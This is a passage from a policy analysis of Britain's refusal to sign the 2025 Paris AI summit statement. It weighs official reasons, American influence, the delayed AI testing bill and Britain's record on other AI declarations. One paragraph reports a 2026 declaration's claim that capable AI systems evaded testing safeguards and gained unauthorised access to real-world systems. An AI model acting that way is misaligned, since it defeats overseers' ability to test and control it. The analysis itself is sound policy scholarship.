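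That answer is less convincing because not everyone close to the government kept to it. Feryal Clark said the same evening that there were areas Britain "didn't quite agree with", Figueiredo and Hersey reported. A Financial Times article, reproduced by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, quoted a person close to the British government who suggested that the wording was "too restrictive".

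"Too restrictive" is nearly the opposite of what the Guardian's source said, though Number 10's phrase "opportunity and security" was just broad enough to cover both complaints. "Too restrictive" is also an odd description of a non-binding statement. The person who used it may not have been an official and may not have known how ministers reached the decision. Still, readers of both newspapers that day had reason to be confused.

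Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* quoted the official reasons but still warned about the lack of a clear explanation. The government did little to correct that impression, as Twycross (2025) was still using the February wording in July.

### Credibility earned at Bletchley

Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

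In the rest of his comment, Dudfield called for "bolder government action" in the UK against AI-generated misinformation, and objected that ministers were leaving technology companies to decide how to define, label and handle it. Signing the Paris declaration would not have changed that, because the signatories promised little on misinformation. His argument is stronger as a point about intentions, because a government that will not endorse even a loose promise may seem unlikely to write strict rules.

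Adam Leon Smith, an AI expert at BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, told Computer Weekly that 88% of the technology experts BCS surveyed in 2024 thought it important for Britain to take a lead in shaping global ethical standards for AI and other high-stakes technologies.

That is a large majority, but the survey came before the Paris Statement and asked about leadership in general, so it does not measure support for signing. Leon Smith did not treat it as evidence of that support, and said the richest countries would have to show they could work together "whether that's through a declaration or not". A country can also lead by rejecting a weak text and proposing a better one, but Britain published no alternative, so the refusal is hard to defend as leadership of that kind.

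Clark's written answer on Britain's reputation, published on Parallel Parliament, only listed other forums. She could have made a stronger case by citing AISI's tests of advanced models, which gave Britain much of its credibility and continued whether or not it signed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the summit had gone badly, wrote for RUSI after the refusal that Britain and the United States had the strongest technical expertise on major AI security problems. He wanted the two countries to work together and bring in allies later. Canada, which did sign, renewed its AI partnership with Britain in October 2026.

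Britain seems to have kept its standing among the specialists and allies who cared most about testing. But Dudfield was concerned with a wider reputation that included ethics and public trust, and technical skill does little to address that concern. Nobody appears to have measured whether that reputation suffered. The February critics were predicting harm, so they used words such as "risks".

### A statement not worth a quarrel

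Mike Bracken, a founding partner at the consultancy Public Digital, thought the declaration was getting too much attention and called the summit's practical work "far more important than the communique". He told Computer Weekly that he had been to many government events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and that the ones that mattered produced "institutions, money, change and delivery". He saw such results in Paris in the coalition on sustainable AI and in Current AI, a new foundation for AI in the public interest. He also valued France's funding, the backing for open-source tools and the detailed work on how public bodies could share data. He expected diplomatic relations to improve as countries worked together on these projects.

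Benedict Macon-Cooney, chief policy strategist at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, made a similar argument. He told The Times, "All that matters now is practical action," and said Britain's leadership would depend on what it built.

If Bracken was right, Britain had little to lose whether it signed or refused, so his argument does not help the government explain why it accepted the bad headlines. By his own test, Britain's week in Paris was mixed, because it joined the sustainability coalition but was not a founder of the public interest platform.

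Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the software security company Black Duck, thought the disagreement had practical consequences. In ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, he described a "growing Atlantic AI rift" and warned companies that following existing privacy laws might not be enough to keep them operating everywhere. That is reasonable advice about diverging national laws, but a British signature would not have changed those laws, and the European Union's AI Act would still have differed from the British and American approaches.

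### Support from business

The clearest welcome came from UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, whose chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that it "cautiously" welcomed the refusal. He agreed that environmental responsibility was important but questioned how to balance it with the industry's growing need for energy. He also hoped the government would look for more pragmatic solutions while "retaining opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

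The government gave neither of the reasons for which Flagg praised it. Ministers never complained about the passages on sustainability, and Britain joined the summit's coalition on sustainable AI on the same day, so energy is unlikely to have been why it refused to sign. Number 10 also denied that the decision was about the United States.

UKAI was less united than his comment suggests. Matt Warman, a former Conservative digital minister who had become a director of the trade body, told The Times that Britain was right to do all it could to attract American investment. But he said some areas, such as regulation and open-source work, "undoubtedly" needed international cooperation for the public good. He seemed to regret the failure to agree on wording, which he thought was probably a sign of further disagreements.

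UKAI did not speak for the whole industry. *AI Safety Summit* (2025), a diary of the summit's last day by techUK, another technology trade association, describes panels and receptions in Paris and London but does not mention the UK's refusal to sign. techUK had supported events at the British Embassy before the summit, so it may have had reasons to be tactful.

Among executives, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to sharing the government's concern. According to The Times, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" to ensure that democracies controlled AI and to prepare for threats from the technology. However, he was criticising the whole summit and did not say Britain was right to refuse to sign. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, told Sky News about dangers much like those the government cited, including hacking and bioweapons.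 But he drew a different lesson from them, warning that "bad things can happen" if countries race ahead and "are not jointly managing the risks".

Flagg's reasons, which differ from the official ones, show that the refusal pleased part of an audience the government was courting, and that it did so because of growth and American partnerships. Ministers therefore had something to gain from the decision that they did not mention. This does not prove that the official reasons were false, since a trade body promotes its members' interests and can welcome a decision for reasons the government never considered. Ministers need not have been thinking of Washington, since Critch and Luke's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* traces the refusal mainly to Labour's plans for economic growth. Those outside government who defended the refusal on security grounds were mostly writers on AI safety, such as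 the RUSI contributors who saw it as a possible defence of Bletchley.

### How the press and a hostile blogger read it

Journalists disagreed about whether to accept the security explanation. The Times reported that Britain had "snubbed" France and that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington", although it also printed the spokesman's statement in full. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, accepted the official account and thought Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Sky News also took Britain's objection to be that the text did not go far enough.

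Richard Murphy, a campaigner on tax and economics, wrote one of the most hostile comments on his blog, Tax Research UK. He concluded that Starmer was "pandering to Trump", that the government no longer saw sustainability as in the national interest, and that it expected growth to come from refusing to cooperate. He relied on an early version of the Guardian's story, and quoted its line that neither country had immediately explained its decision. The sustainability coalition counts against his second conclusion, and the first is still a suspicion. Flagg also connected the refusal with the United States and with sustainability, and differed from Murphy mainly in welcoming it.

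### The political parties

Political parties said little outside Parliament about the refusal to sign. The Liberal Democrats' *AI summit* (2025), a press release from the day before it, attacks Starmer for not going to Paris. Ed Davey called his absence "deeply disappointing" and said Britain could make AI safe only by "taking our seat at the table and working with other countries". He was also worried about Elon Musk's hold over the Trump administration and the rise of Chinese AI companies. Davey was criticising Starmer's absence, but his argument would also have applied to the refusal to sign.

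Lord Clement-Jones did more than his leader to keep attention on the subject. On 14 February he was a guest on Chatham House's *After Paris* (2025), a podcast about the summit and the two refusals to sign. In April he challenged the government over the decision in the Lords, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records.

By April 2026 the Liberal Democrats had a much fuller policy on American technology. In *Lib Dems announce plan for AI Digital Independence* (2026), the party's science spokesperson, Victoria Collins, said Britain had been content to be "a digital colony of Silicon Valley". The party counted nearly £8 billion of active government contracts with large American technology firms, and called dependence on foreign AI and cloud services a direct threat to national security. It proposed a single AI regulator with a statutory code, and wanted the government to treat some kinds of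 AI-enabled fraud as a national security priority. The announcement does not mention the Paris Statement, but it shows how differently politicians could use the phrase "national security", since the Liberal Democrats saw American suppliers as part of the problem.

Brief searches found no statement outside Parliament from the Conservatives or the Greens about the refusal, which is weak evidence that neither party issued one. Warman had been a Conservative minister, but he was speaking for UKAI.

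An anonymous Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The MP saw a real risk that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would stop giving AISI access to their latest models, given how "hands-off" Trump was becoming. AISI depended on voluntary access, so losing it would have made it harder for Britain to test those models for the dangers that Kyle listed three days later. On this view, staying close to Washington helped protect national security. The MP's security argument was more specific than any that ministers gave for the refusal, and it contradicts Number 10's insistence that the decision had nothing to do with the United States.

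## Whether London was following Washington

Number 10 said on 11 February 2025 that Britain's refusal to sign had nothing to do with the United States, but many people suspected otherwise. There are three possible explanations. Britain may have refused because the United States did. It may have acted on its own priorities and would have refused regardless. Or it may have had its own doubts about the Paris Statement but acted on them only because the United States had also refused, which meant that Britain would not be alone in annoying France and might gain some goodwill in Washington.

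These explanations lead to different expectations about what Britain did and when:

| | Britain followed Washington | Britain acted on its own priorities | Britain had doubts and used the American refusal as cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it formed its objections | After learning the American position, if it had any | Without regard to the American position | Without regard to the American position |
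| When it decided to refuse | After learning the American position | At any time | After learning the American position |
| What it objected to | The same things as the Americans, or nothing definite | Whatever conflicted with British policy | Whatever conflicted with British policy, perhaps without pressing hard |
| What it would have done if the United States had signed | Signed | Refused | Probably signed |

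The bottom row would settle most of the question, but nobody can observe it. Following Washington and using it as cover look much the same from outside, because in both cases the government would wait for the Americans and then refuse. Telling them apart would require a British objection that predates the American ones.

### What the Americans objected to

JD Vance told the summit on 11 February, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He described gatherings about new technology as "too self-conscious, too risk averse", which The Guardian took as a criticism of the Bletchley summit. The American law firm Mintz summarised his priorities in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) as keeping American AI the global gold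 standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making its growth good for workers.

Vance also said that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America would not accept it. He singled out the EU's rules on online content and data protection. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the warning probably also covered Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates what people can see on the internet. If so, Vance was warning Britain too, and it had a reason to avoid irritating America further.

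The United States did not officially explain why it refused to sign. According to the Times article reproduced by Storyfa, the Trump administration opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language. CSIS reported that the Americans also disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment. The organisers kept both adjectives in the title, where they appear in the 30 January draft printed by Transformer and in the final text.

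Britain's stated complaint was almost the opposite of Vance's. He thought governments worried too much about safety, while the UK government said in its press statement that the declaration did too little about national security. CSIS and the Law Gazette both drew this contrast, but they relied on the press statement for the British side, so neither confirms that the statement was true.

The difference between the British and American stated reasons is weaker evidence than it looks that the UK decided independently. A government acting on its own priorities would give different reasons from the American ones, but so would a government that was following Washington and wanted to hide it, because repeating Vance's complaint would confirm the suspicion.

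The two governments' language also overlapped in places. Number 10 said the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and Vance had spoken about both that morning. LBC reported him as saying that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI to strengthen their military intelligence" and to undermine other countries' national security. He was plainly talking about China, whose vice-premier was sitting a few yards away. Three days later, Peter Kyle listed dangers that mostly concerned what criminals, terrorists and hostile states could do with AI, whoever had built it. China's signature could have bothered both governments, but no British minister gave it as a reason for refusing to sign.

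The side agreements Britain backed that week are better evidence of whether it was following Washington than its public statements. The French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) lists four in a bulletin on British technology policy. Britain joined the coalition on sustainable AI and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work, endorsed a joint analysis of AI's cybersecurity risks, and signed a declaration on AI and gender under an international partnership against online harassment and abuse.

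Britain signed side agreements on sustainability and gender, which a government that shared the American objections would have been unlikely to do. This is strong evidence against the idea that Britain refused to sign the declaration because it agreed with the Americans about the wording. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Britain wanted to please them, because newspapers paid little attention to the side agreements. Britain could sign those and still side with the United States on the one document that made headlines.

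The bulletin is also the closest thing to an official French account of the British refusal. French officials attributed it to "divergences" over the global governance of AI, a lack of guarantees on security, and the national interest. They did not accuse Britain of following Washington, though they noted in brackets that the Americans had not signed either. "Divergences" suggests more disagreement than the British complaint about a lack of clarity, and it fits Feryal Clark's remark that Britain disagreed with parts of the text. But the officials may only have been paraphrasing the press statement, and they had good reason to be polite about a neighbour.

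### The last two days

The text was nearly finished before the summit began. Anyone who had seen a draft could guess that the Americans would dislike it, and Transformer had predicted this when it published the leaked version.

Herbie Bradley, the former AISI employee, advised Britain to consider refusing to sign if the Americans refused, which comes close to describing the use of an American refusal as cover. He did not claim to know the government's plans, but the idea was public before the summit opened, so British officials would not have needed Vance's speech to think of it.

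On Monday 10 February, reports appeared that American officials were unhappy with the wording. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that Kyle then told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations" and was "engaging fully with the French". He called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". The same day, Politico's sources said that Britain would not sign.

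By Tuesday British journalists were connecting the British and American refusals. In The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, the Press Association cited reports that Britain would not sign "after the US reportedly raised concerns". Both refusals were confirmed soon after Vance spoke.

If Politico's sources were right, Britain had decided before the speech, so the speech cannot have been the cause. The American objections became public first and could have influenced the decision, but the order of events is weak evidence that they did. Both governments faced the same deadline on the same text, and diplomats often leave a refusal until the end in the hope of getting changes, so the two might have refused within hours of each other even if they had never spoken.

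Kyle's remark about negotiations is more useful, but it is also ambiguous. It could mean that Britain was still asking for changes three days after the EU had circulated what it regarded as the text for adoption, or that Britain was holding off while it waited for the Americans. In a written answer on 7 March, Clark said Britain had "worked hard to agree text", which supports the first reading. If she was right, Britain had objections of its own, which makes it less likely that it simply followed Washington. But she did not say when Britain had raised them, and it could have negotiated sincerely while also watching what the United States did.

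Starmer's spokesperson said Britain was "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is hard to take literally. The press had reported the American objections the day before, and Kyle had just said that Britain "absolutely" engaged with the United States. However, Washington had given no official reasons, and British spokespeople generally avoid explaining another government's decisions. This explains why the spokesperson would claim not to know the US reasons better than it explains the claim not to know the US position.

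The spokesperson's claim not to know what the US was doing does not show that Britain followed the Americans. A government that had decided independently would also have known what its closest ally was doing, and could safely have said so. But because the US position had been so widely reported, the claim made the government's other denials less believable, including the statement that "This isn't about the US."

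On Monday, the eve of the refusal, Kyle, the minister in charge, also made two public promises that do not sound like those of a government trying to please Washington. He said Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease the Americans, and that it would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, which would involve American companies. Vance was about to attack both policies, and The Times reported the promises alongside his warning about foreign governments and American technology firms.

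### The AI bill

On 24 February, thirteen days after the refusal, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill that was to introduce the promised mandatory testing. The headline, *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025), gives one motive. A Labour source gave a slightly different one, that the government was reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI firms.

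The bill had been modest from the start. On 4 December 2024 Kyle told MPs that developers would not face stricter testing conditions under the law than under the voluntary scheme, and that he wanted to avoid "over-regulation" (Hersey, 2024, *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*). Trump had won the election a month earlier but had not taken office, so Kyle's caution predates any pressure from the new administration, though he may already have been thinking about it.

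Ministers later delayed AI legislation again. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*, a brief secondary account, describes a plan for a broader bill that would also cover copyright and probably not reach Parliament until after May 2026. The earlier, narrower bill would have required companies to submit large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for safety checks.

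The delay is the best evidence that American preferences were affecting British AI policy that month. A testing law would have had far greater consequences than a signature on a non-binding statement. If ministers were willing to delay the law partly to align with Washington, it is easy to believe that they would also withhold their signature. The delay also fits badly with refusing to sign on security grounds, because compulsory tests would have addressed some of the dangers Kyle named in Munich.

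The bill's delay is limited evidence that London was following Washington when it declined to sign the Paris Statement. The Labour source attributed the delay to competition for investment, a motive the government had before Trump returned, so the delay could reflect British growth policy as much as American influence. The bill would also have imposed duties on American companies, which Vance had warned foreign governments against, while the Paris Statement imposed none. Washington therefore had much more reason to care about the bill, and evidence that it influenced the delay is only indirect evidence that it influenced the decision not to sign.

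### What Britain stood to lose

The Labour MP who spoke to the Guardian gave the most specific account of British dependence, saying that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic might cut off AISI's access to their latest models. In an early version of the article, the MP also said that Britain's best route to strong rules for frontier AI was one that "builds our regulatory capability, not one which continues to push regulation". Half an hour later, the Guardian had replaced most of this with a paraphrase that named no companies.

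The strategy is coherent, because a country that cannot examine the most advanced models is badly placed to write rules for them. But the MP was giving an opinion about Britain's options and did not claim to know how ministers had reached their decision. The argument is also about pushing regulation, whereas the Paris Statement does not regulate any company. Signing the statement would have endangered AISI's access to models only if doing so had annoyed the Trump administration enough for the companies to notice.

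Britain had little reason to fear that signing the declaration would upset Anthropic. The company's chief executive was disappointed by the summit, and three days later the company signed its agreement with the British government. According to the Direction générale du Trésor, Anthropic and AISI also agreed to work together on studying and reducing AI risks. Officials were presumably finishing the agreement during the summit, so they had good reason to value relations with American developers that week, but nothing suggests that Anthropic cared whether Britain signed the declaration.

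Trade was a broader worry. Figueiredo and Hersey reported speculation on the day that Britain had sided with the United States mainly "to foster further engagement". Critch and Luke noted that press commentators had explained the government's change of direction on AI as part of an effort to avoid tariffs and stay on good terms with Washington. Ed Davey's question to Starmer on 12 February showed that politicians were thinking about the threat of tariffs.

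Tasioulas and colleagues thought the same pressure was pushing the EU towards lighter regulation. They called it a "Trump factor", made up of tariff threats and American refusals to join international efforts. They mentioned Emmanuel Macron's hints about simpler rules and the EU's decision to abandon a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI.

The EU and all its members signed the Paris Statement, as did Japan, Australia and Canada. Canada depends on trade with the United States far more than Britain does. France hosted the event, wrote the text and courted American investors in the same week. Fear of American tariffs was therefore not enough to make a government refuse.

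This comparison seriously weakens the claim that Britain followed Washington because, as a dependent ally, it had no choice. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Britain followed in the hope of gaining something. Britain was outside the EU and could make its own trade deal, so ministers might have expected a small favour to count for more. There is no evidence that anyone in Washington asked for the favour or offered anything in return.

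### British reasons older than the Trump administration

Critch and Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, make the fullest case for a domestic explanation in their article for Queen Mary University of London's Mile End Institute. They argue that British governments have alternated between emphasising AI's potential for growth and its risks. Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy treated AI mainly as a source of growth. Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak gave more weight to its risks, an emphasis that peaked with the Bletchley summit. Starmer then returned to growth, and Critch and Luke see the refusal to sign as part of that shift.

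The dates support the view that Britain chose its AI policy independently of the Trump administration. Kyle commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan in the government's first months, before the November 2024 US election, and published it in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote it, called for twenty times more public computing power for AI research by 2030 and for zones where developers could build data centres more easily. He presented Britain's light rules as a strength and advised it to keep its advantage over "other more regulated jurisdictions".

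Critch and Luke found the same attitude elsewhere in the government. Ministers had told regulators to do more for growth, and Doug Gurr, who had close ties to the technology industry, had replaced the chair of the competition authority. The government's science adviser told a committee of MPs that "if you overregulate in fast-moving technologies you kill them". Vance similarly warned in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". A British minister could therefore have sounded like Vance in February 2025 without copying him.

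The Paris Statement's text weakens Critch and Luke's argument. They describe it as a call for regulation, but the signatories promised no new rules and said they wanted innovation to thrive. A government intent on growth could have signed without changing any policy. Macron, who was just as eager for investment, saw no conflict between that goal and the statement. Growth policy explains why British ministers might have disliked the statement's tone, but not why they thought it worth refusing publicly.

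Their explanation also gives little support to the official one. If Britain refused to sign because it wanted light regulation, it was acting on its own priorities, but not the ones in the press statement. The evidence that Britain set its own policy is therefore much stronger for "opportunity" than for national security, which Kyle told the Commons had "prevented us from signing". For security, the best evidence is AISI's work on weapons and cyber-attacks, which also began long before Trump returned to office.

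Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the refusal to both the existing British preference for lighter rules and "a strategic alignment with the US". They were judging from public events, and did not say which motive mattered more or whether either would have been enough alone. Critch and Luke's view is closer to this than their emphasis suggests, since they conclude only that American pressure was not the sole cause.

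Of the three explanations, the use of cover fits the public evidence best. It accounts for the side agreements and the policies that predate Trump, which a government merely following Washington would not have needed. It also accounts for the late decision and Britain's failure to press its objections in public, which are harder to explain if ministers cared enough about the text to refuse it alone. But this explanation is compatible with almost any mixture of motives, so its good fit should count for less than it would for a stricter one. The evidence is also consistent with Britain having pressed hard over security wording, lost the argument, and been ready to refuse whatever Washington did.

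### Later evidence

Britain's renaming of AISI made observers more confident that London was following Washington. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) reported that Britain was reshaping its approach "to better align with the US". Britain renamed its institute before the US did, but CSIS reported widespread rumours during the summit that the American institute would soon drop the word "safety" too. It did so in June 2025, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. British officials may have heard the rumours, but no one has shown that they acted on them.

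Kyle later toured the United States to promote Britain as a place to invest in AI. He met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia and worked on an economic deal centred on advanced technologies, according to Electronic Specifier's *Peter Kyle pushes for stronger US-UK AI ties*. The two governments announced a trade deal in May 2025 and signed a technology agreement that September.

These deals show how much the government wanted from Washington, and so why American goodwill mattered, but not that refusing to sign helped to win them. Any British government would have sought such agreements, and one that had signed the Paris Statement might have got them too, so the deals fit all three explanations equally well.

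A later dispute bears more directly on the Labour MP's fear. According to the record on Westminster Brief, Lord Markham told the House of Lords on 23 June 2026 that the United States had recently restricted foreigners' access to certain advanced AI models, and asked how Britain would keep reliable access. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the government was building "sovereign capability" in areas of British strength, including AI hardware, and had set up a fund to support it.

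The MP was right that access to American models was fragile, but had expected the companies to withdraw it, perhaps in response to British regulation. Instead, the American government restricted it. If ministers refused to sign in Paris partly to protect that access, the refusal had done little to secure it sixteen months later. The restriction is some evidence of how well that strategy worked, but little evidence of whether ministers had it in mind in February 2025.

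Searches found no memoir, leaked document or freedom-of-information release about the British side of the negotiation, and no interview in which Kyle or Clark described the decision in detail. The letter that Lord Vallance promised Baroness Kramer might have listed the words Britain wanted removed, but that would not show when Britain formed its objections. Dated British comments on the drafts could show this. If British officials had asked for a passage on weapons or cyber-attacks in January, before the American objections were known, it would be very hard to argue that Britain merely followed Washington.

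## What Britain's choices on other AI declarations show

Since 2023 Britain has signed or stayed out of at least ten other international texts on AI, and its choices can be used to test its stated reasons for refusing the Paris Statement. If thin coverage of security and unclear governance were enough for Britain to refuse a text, it should have refused others with the same faults and signed those without them.

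Number 10's complaint, as reported by LBC, was about a declaration on AI as a whole, so the fairest comparisons are with other texts that cover AI broadly. A narrower text, such as one on AI's electricity use, does not need a passage on biological weapons.

| Text | Security content | Governance mechanism | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Strong: misuse and loss of control | Weak: shared research and further summits | Signed, as host | Signed |
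| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Moderate: safety of advanced AI | Moderate: cooperation between national AI institutes | Signed, as co-host | Signed |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Almost none | Almost none | Refused | Refused |
| Coalition on sustainable AI, February 2025 | Outside its subject | Coalition led by France and two UN agencies | Joined | Not established |
| Observatories on AI and work, February 2025 | Outside its subject | Network of observatories | Joined | Not established |
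| Analysis of AI's cyber-security risks, February 2025 | Its whole subject | A shared analysis | Endorsed | Not established |
| Declaration on AI and gender, February 2025 | Online harassment and abuse | An existing international partnership | Signed | Not established |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Very weak: general remarks | None, only voluntary projects | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Strong: AI systems evading safeguards | Strong on paper: mandatory tests, possible new institution | Not signed by 22 September | Not signed by 22 September |
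| Paris Declaration of November 2026 | Strong: cyber-attacks, weapons, loss of control | Moderate: common testing framework, incident reports | Signed | Not signed |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Strong, but about supply chains | Moderate: five working groups | Signed | Signed |

During the week of the Paris summit, France also opened a declaration for signature on human control over weapons that use AI. Whether Britain signed it would be weak evidence about the official reasons for rejecting the Paris Statement, because the Statement covered only civil AI and no minister complained that it neglected autonomous weapons. It would be better evidence for or against the theory that Britain was protecting its freedom to develop AI for defence.

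### Bletchley, Seoul and the smaller agreements in Paris

The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised little on governance beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, writing their own national policies and meeting again. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union added a plan for their AI institutes to cooperate.

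The Bletchley and Seoul declarations both fit the security explanation. Bletchley fits the governance explanation less well, since Britain was content in 2023 with a text that gave no international body any new power. But Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul one, and governments rarely refuse declarations they helped to write, so the two signatures are weak evidence of how Britain would treat a text drafted by someone else.

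Others wrote the four agreements that Britain joined in Paris. On the day of the refusal, Starmer's spokesperson mentioned that Britain was joining other initiatives, according to Reuters. Each of the four agreements covered one subject and gave participants something definite to share or join, which is roughly what a government asking for "practical clarity" might prefer. The cyber-security analysis dealt directly with one of the dangers that Peter Kyle listed three days later.

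Still, joining these agreements required little of Britain, and the press statement of 11 February used two of them to soften the news of the refusal. A government that had rejected the main text for some unstated reason would have had just as much cause to join them.

### New Delhi

Britain endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, held a year after Paris. That summit is the closest match to Paris because it was next in the same series, India had co-chaired the Paris summit, and Keir Starmer was still prime minister. Its declaration was also broad and non-binding.

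*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, pointed out that the US had signed alongside China, Iran and Russia.

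In the "Secure and Trusted AI" section, which is about 100 words long, the endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" and agree that understanding "the potential security aspects" remains important. They do not say what those aspects are. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "misuse", "threat", "weapons" or "cyber", and it does not mention crime or loss of human control.

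The New Delhi declaration improves on the Paris Statement in one narrow respect, because it uses the word "security" twice and the Paris Statement never does. It is worse in another, because the Paris Statement discusses safety and praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, while the New Delhi declaration never uses the word "safety" or mentions the earlier summits. It also does not answer the "harder questions around national security" that Britain had wanted addressed in 2025.

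For protection, the endorsers look to "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. The Commons could help a government with no testing institute of its own, but it would add much less for Britain, which already had AISI.

The governance content is even thinner, and the word "governance" does not appear. The declaration covers seven subjects, from access to computing resources to energy efficiency, and attaches at least one project or set of principles to each. The endorsers describe these and other measures as "voluntary" ten times. Six times they "take note" of something, which is among the weakest forms of acknowledgment in diplomatic language. They do not name a next summit or give any UN body a role, whereas the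 Paris Statement included a commitment to start two UN bodies.

The New Delhi declaration was no better than the Paris one on the two points Britain objected to in its press statement, but Britain signed it. This is the strongest evidence from any other declaration against the official explanation. It suggests that the lack of a serious passage on security or a clear plan for governance was not enough on its own to make Britain refuse.

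A defender of the government could argue that it was consistent to reject the Paris declaration as unclear on global governance and still endorse the New Delhi declaration. The Paris declaration promised to align existing governance efforts without explaining how, while the New Delhi declaration avoided global governance and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. This is a reasonable defence on governance, but it does not work for security, because Britain had complained that the Paris declaration left that subject out.

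A better reply is that Britain may have objected to particular passages in the Paris declaration. Feryal Clark told MLex in 2025 that there were areas of the text Britain "didn't quite agree with". The New Delhi declaration contained very little to disagree with. It referred to "respecting national sovereignty" and national laws, and it omitted the long Paris list of subjects for global reflection. The Paris declaration had focused on open AI models, while the New Delhi declaration supported open-source applications only "where appropriate". Objections to the text would explain why Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration but not the Paris one. But that was not the official reason, and Clark never gave an example of a passage Britain disagreed with.

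The same changes removed language that Washington had reportedly disliked. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" do not appear in the New Delhi text, and the passage on resources refers to efficiency instead. The comparison therefore cannot show whether Britain had its own objections to the Paris wording or was keeping close to the United States.

Britain's position had also changed. With the United States signing, a second refusal would have left Britain, which founded the summits, almost alone among large Western countries, and would have offended India. Ministers could have thought the New Delhi declaration just as weak as the Paris one but endorsed it to avoid those consequences. If so, the quality of the text did not decide the matter in 2026, which leaves open whether it did in 2025. The government could strengthen its case by explaining what made the New Delhi text acceptable and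 the Paris text unacceptable.

### A strong text Britain did not sign

Two declarations in the autumn of 2026 focused mainly on the security dangers that Paris and New Delhi left out. Norway and Finland promoted the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. Its signatories write that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

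They asked companies to make testing mandatory before releasing models and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

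If Britain chose declarations by how seriously they treated security and how clearly they described governance, it had reason to sign this one. The signatories proposed only to explore the institution, but they did describe its job, which the Paris Statement had not done for any new mechanism. Yet Britain is not on the Finnish page's list of signatories, which names the leaders of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission. The list includes Australia, Canada and Norway, which are intelligence-sharing or Nordic partners of Britain. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the UK, the US, China, France, Japan and India had not signed.

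Britain's absence from the September list could have innocent explanations. According to Stanciuc, Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. A prime minister planning his own agreement might not want to adopt someone else's terms first. The Call also stayed open for endorsement, so the list shows only Britain's position at the time.

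The request for mandatory testing may have been a harder problem. British ministers had promised to require this testing, then delayed the law that would have done so. By signing, Britain would have urged companies and other governments to accept something it had not enacted at home. If that was the obstacle, Britain declined to sign because the text went too far, whereas its complaint about the Paris declaration was that it did not go far enough.

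### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron hosted another meeting, partly by video, which produced the Paris Declaration of November 2026, also called the Paris Call. Britain's position on the declaration differs from one list to another.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and states that the list "is being updated". The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine. Both give 9 November as the date of signing. The Dutch list is later, so Britain did sign, but reports based on the first list left it out, including Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris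 Call* (2026), which still gave six countries on the evening of 10 November.

The United States is on neither list. Stanciuc reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

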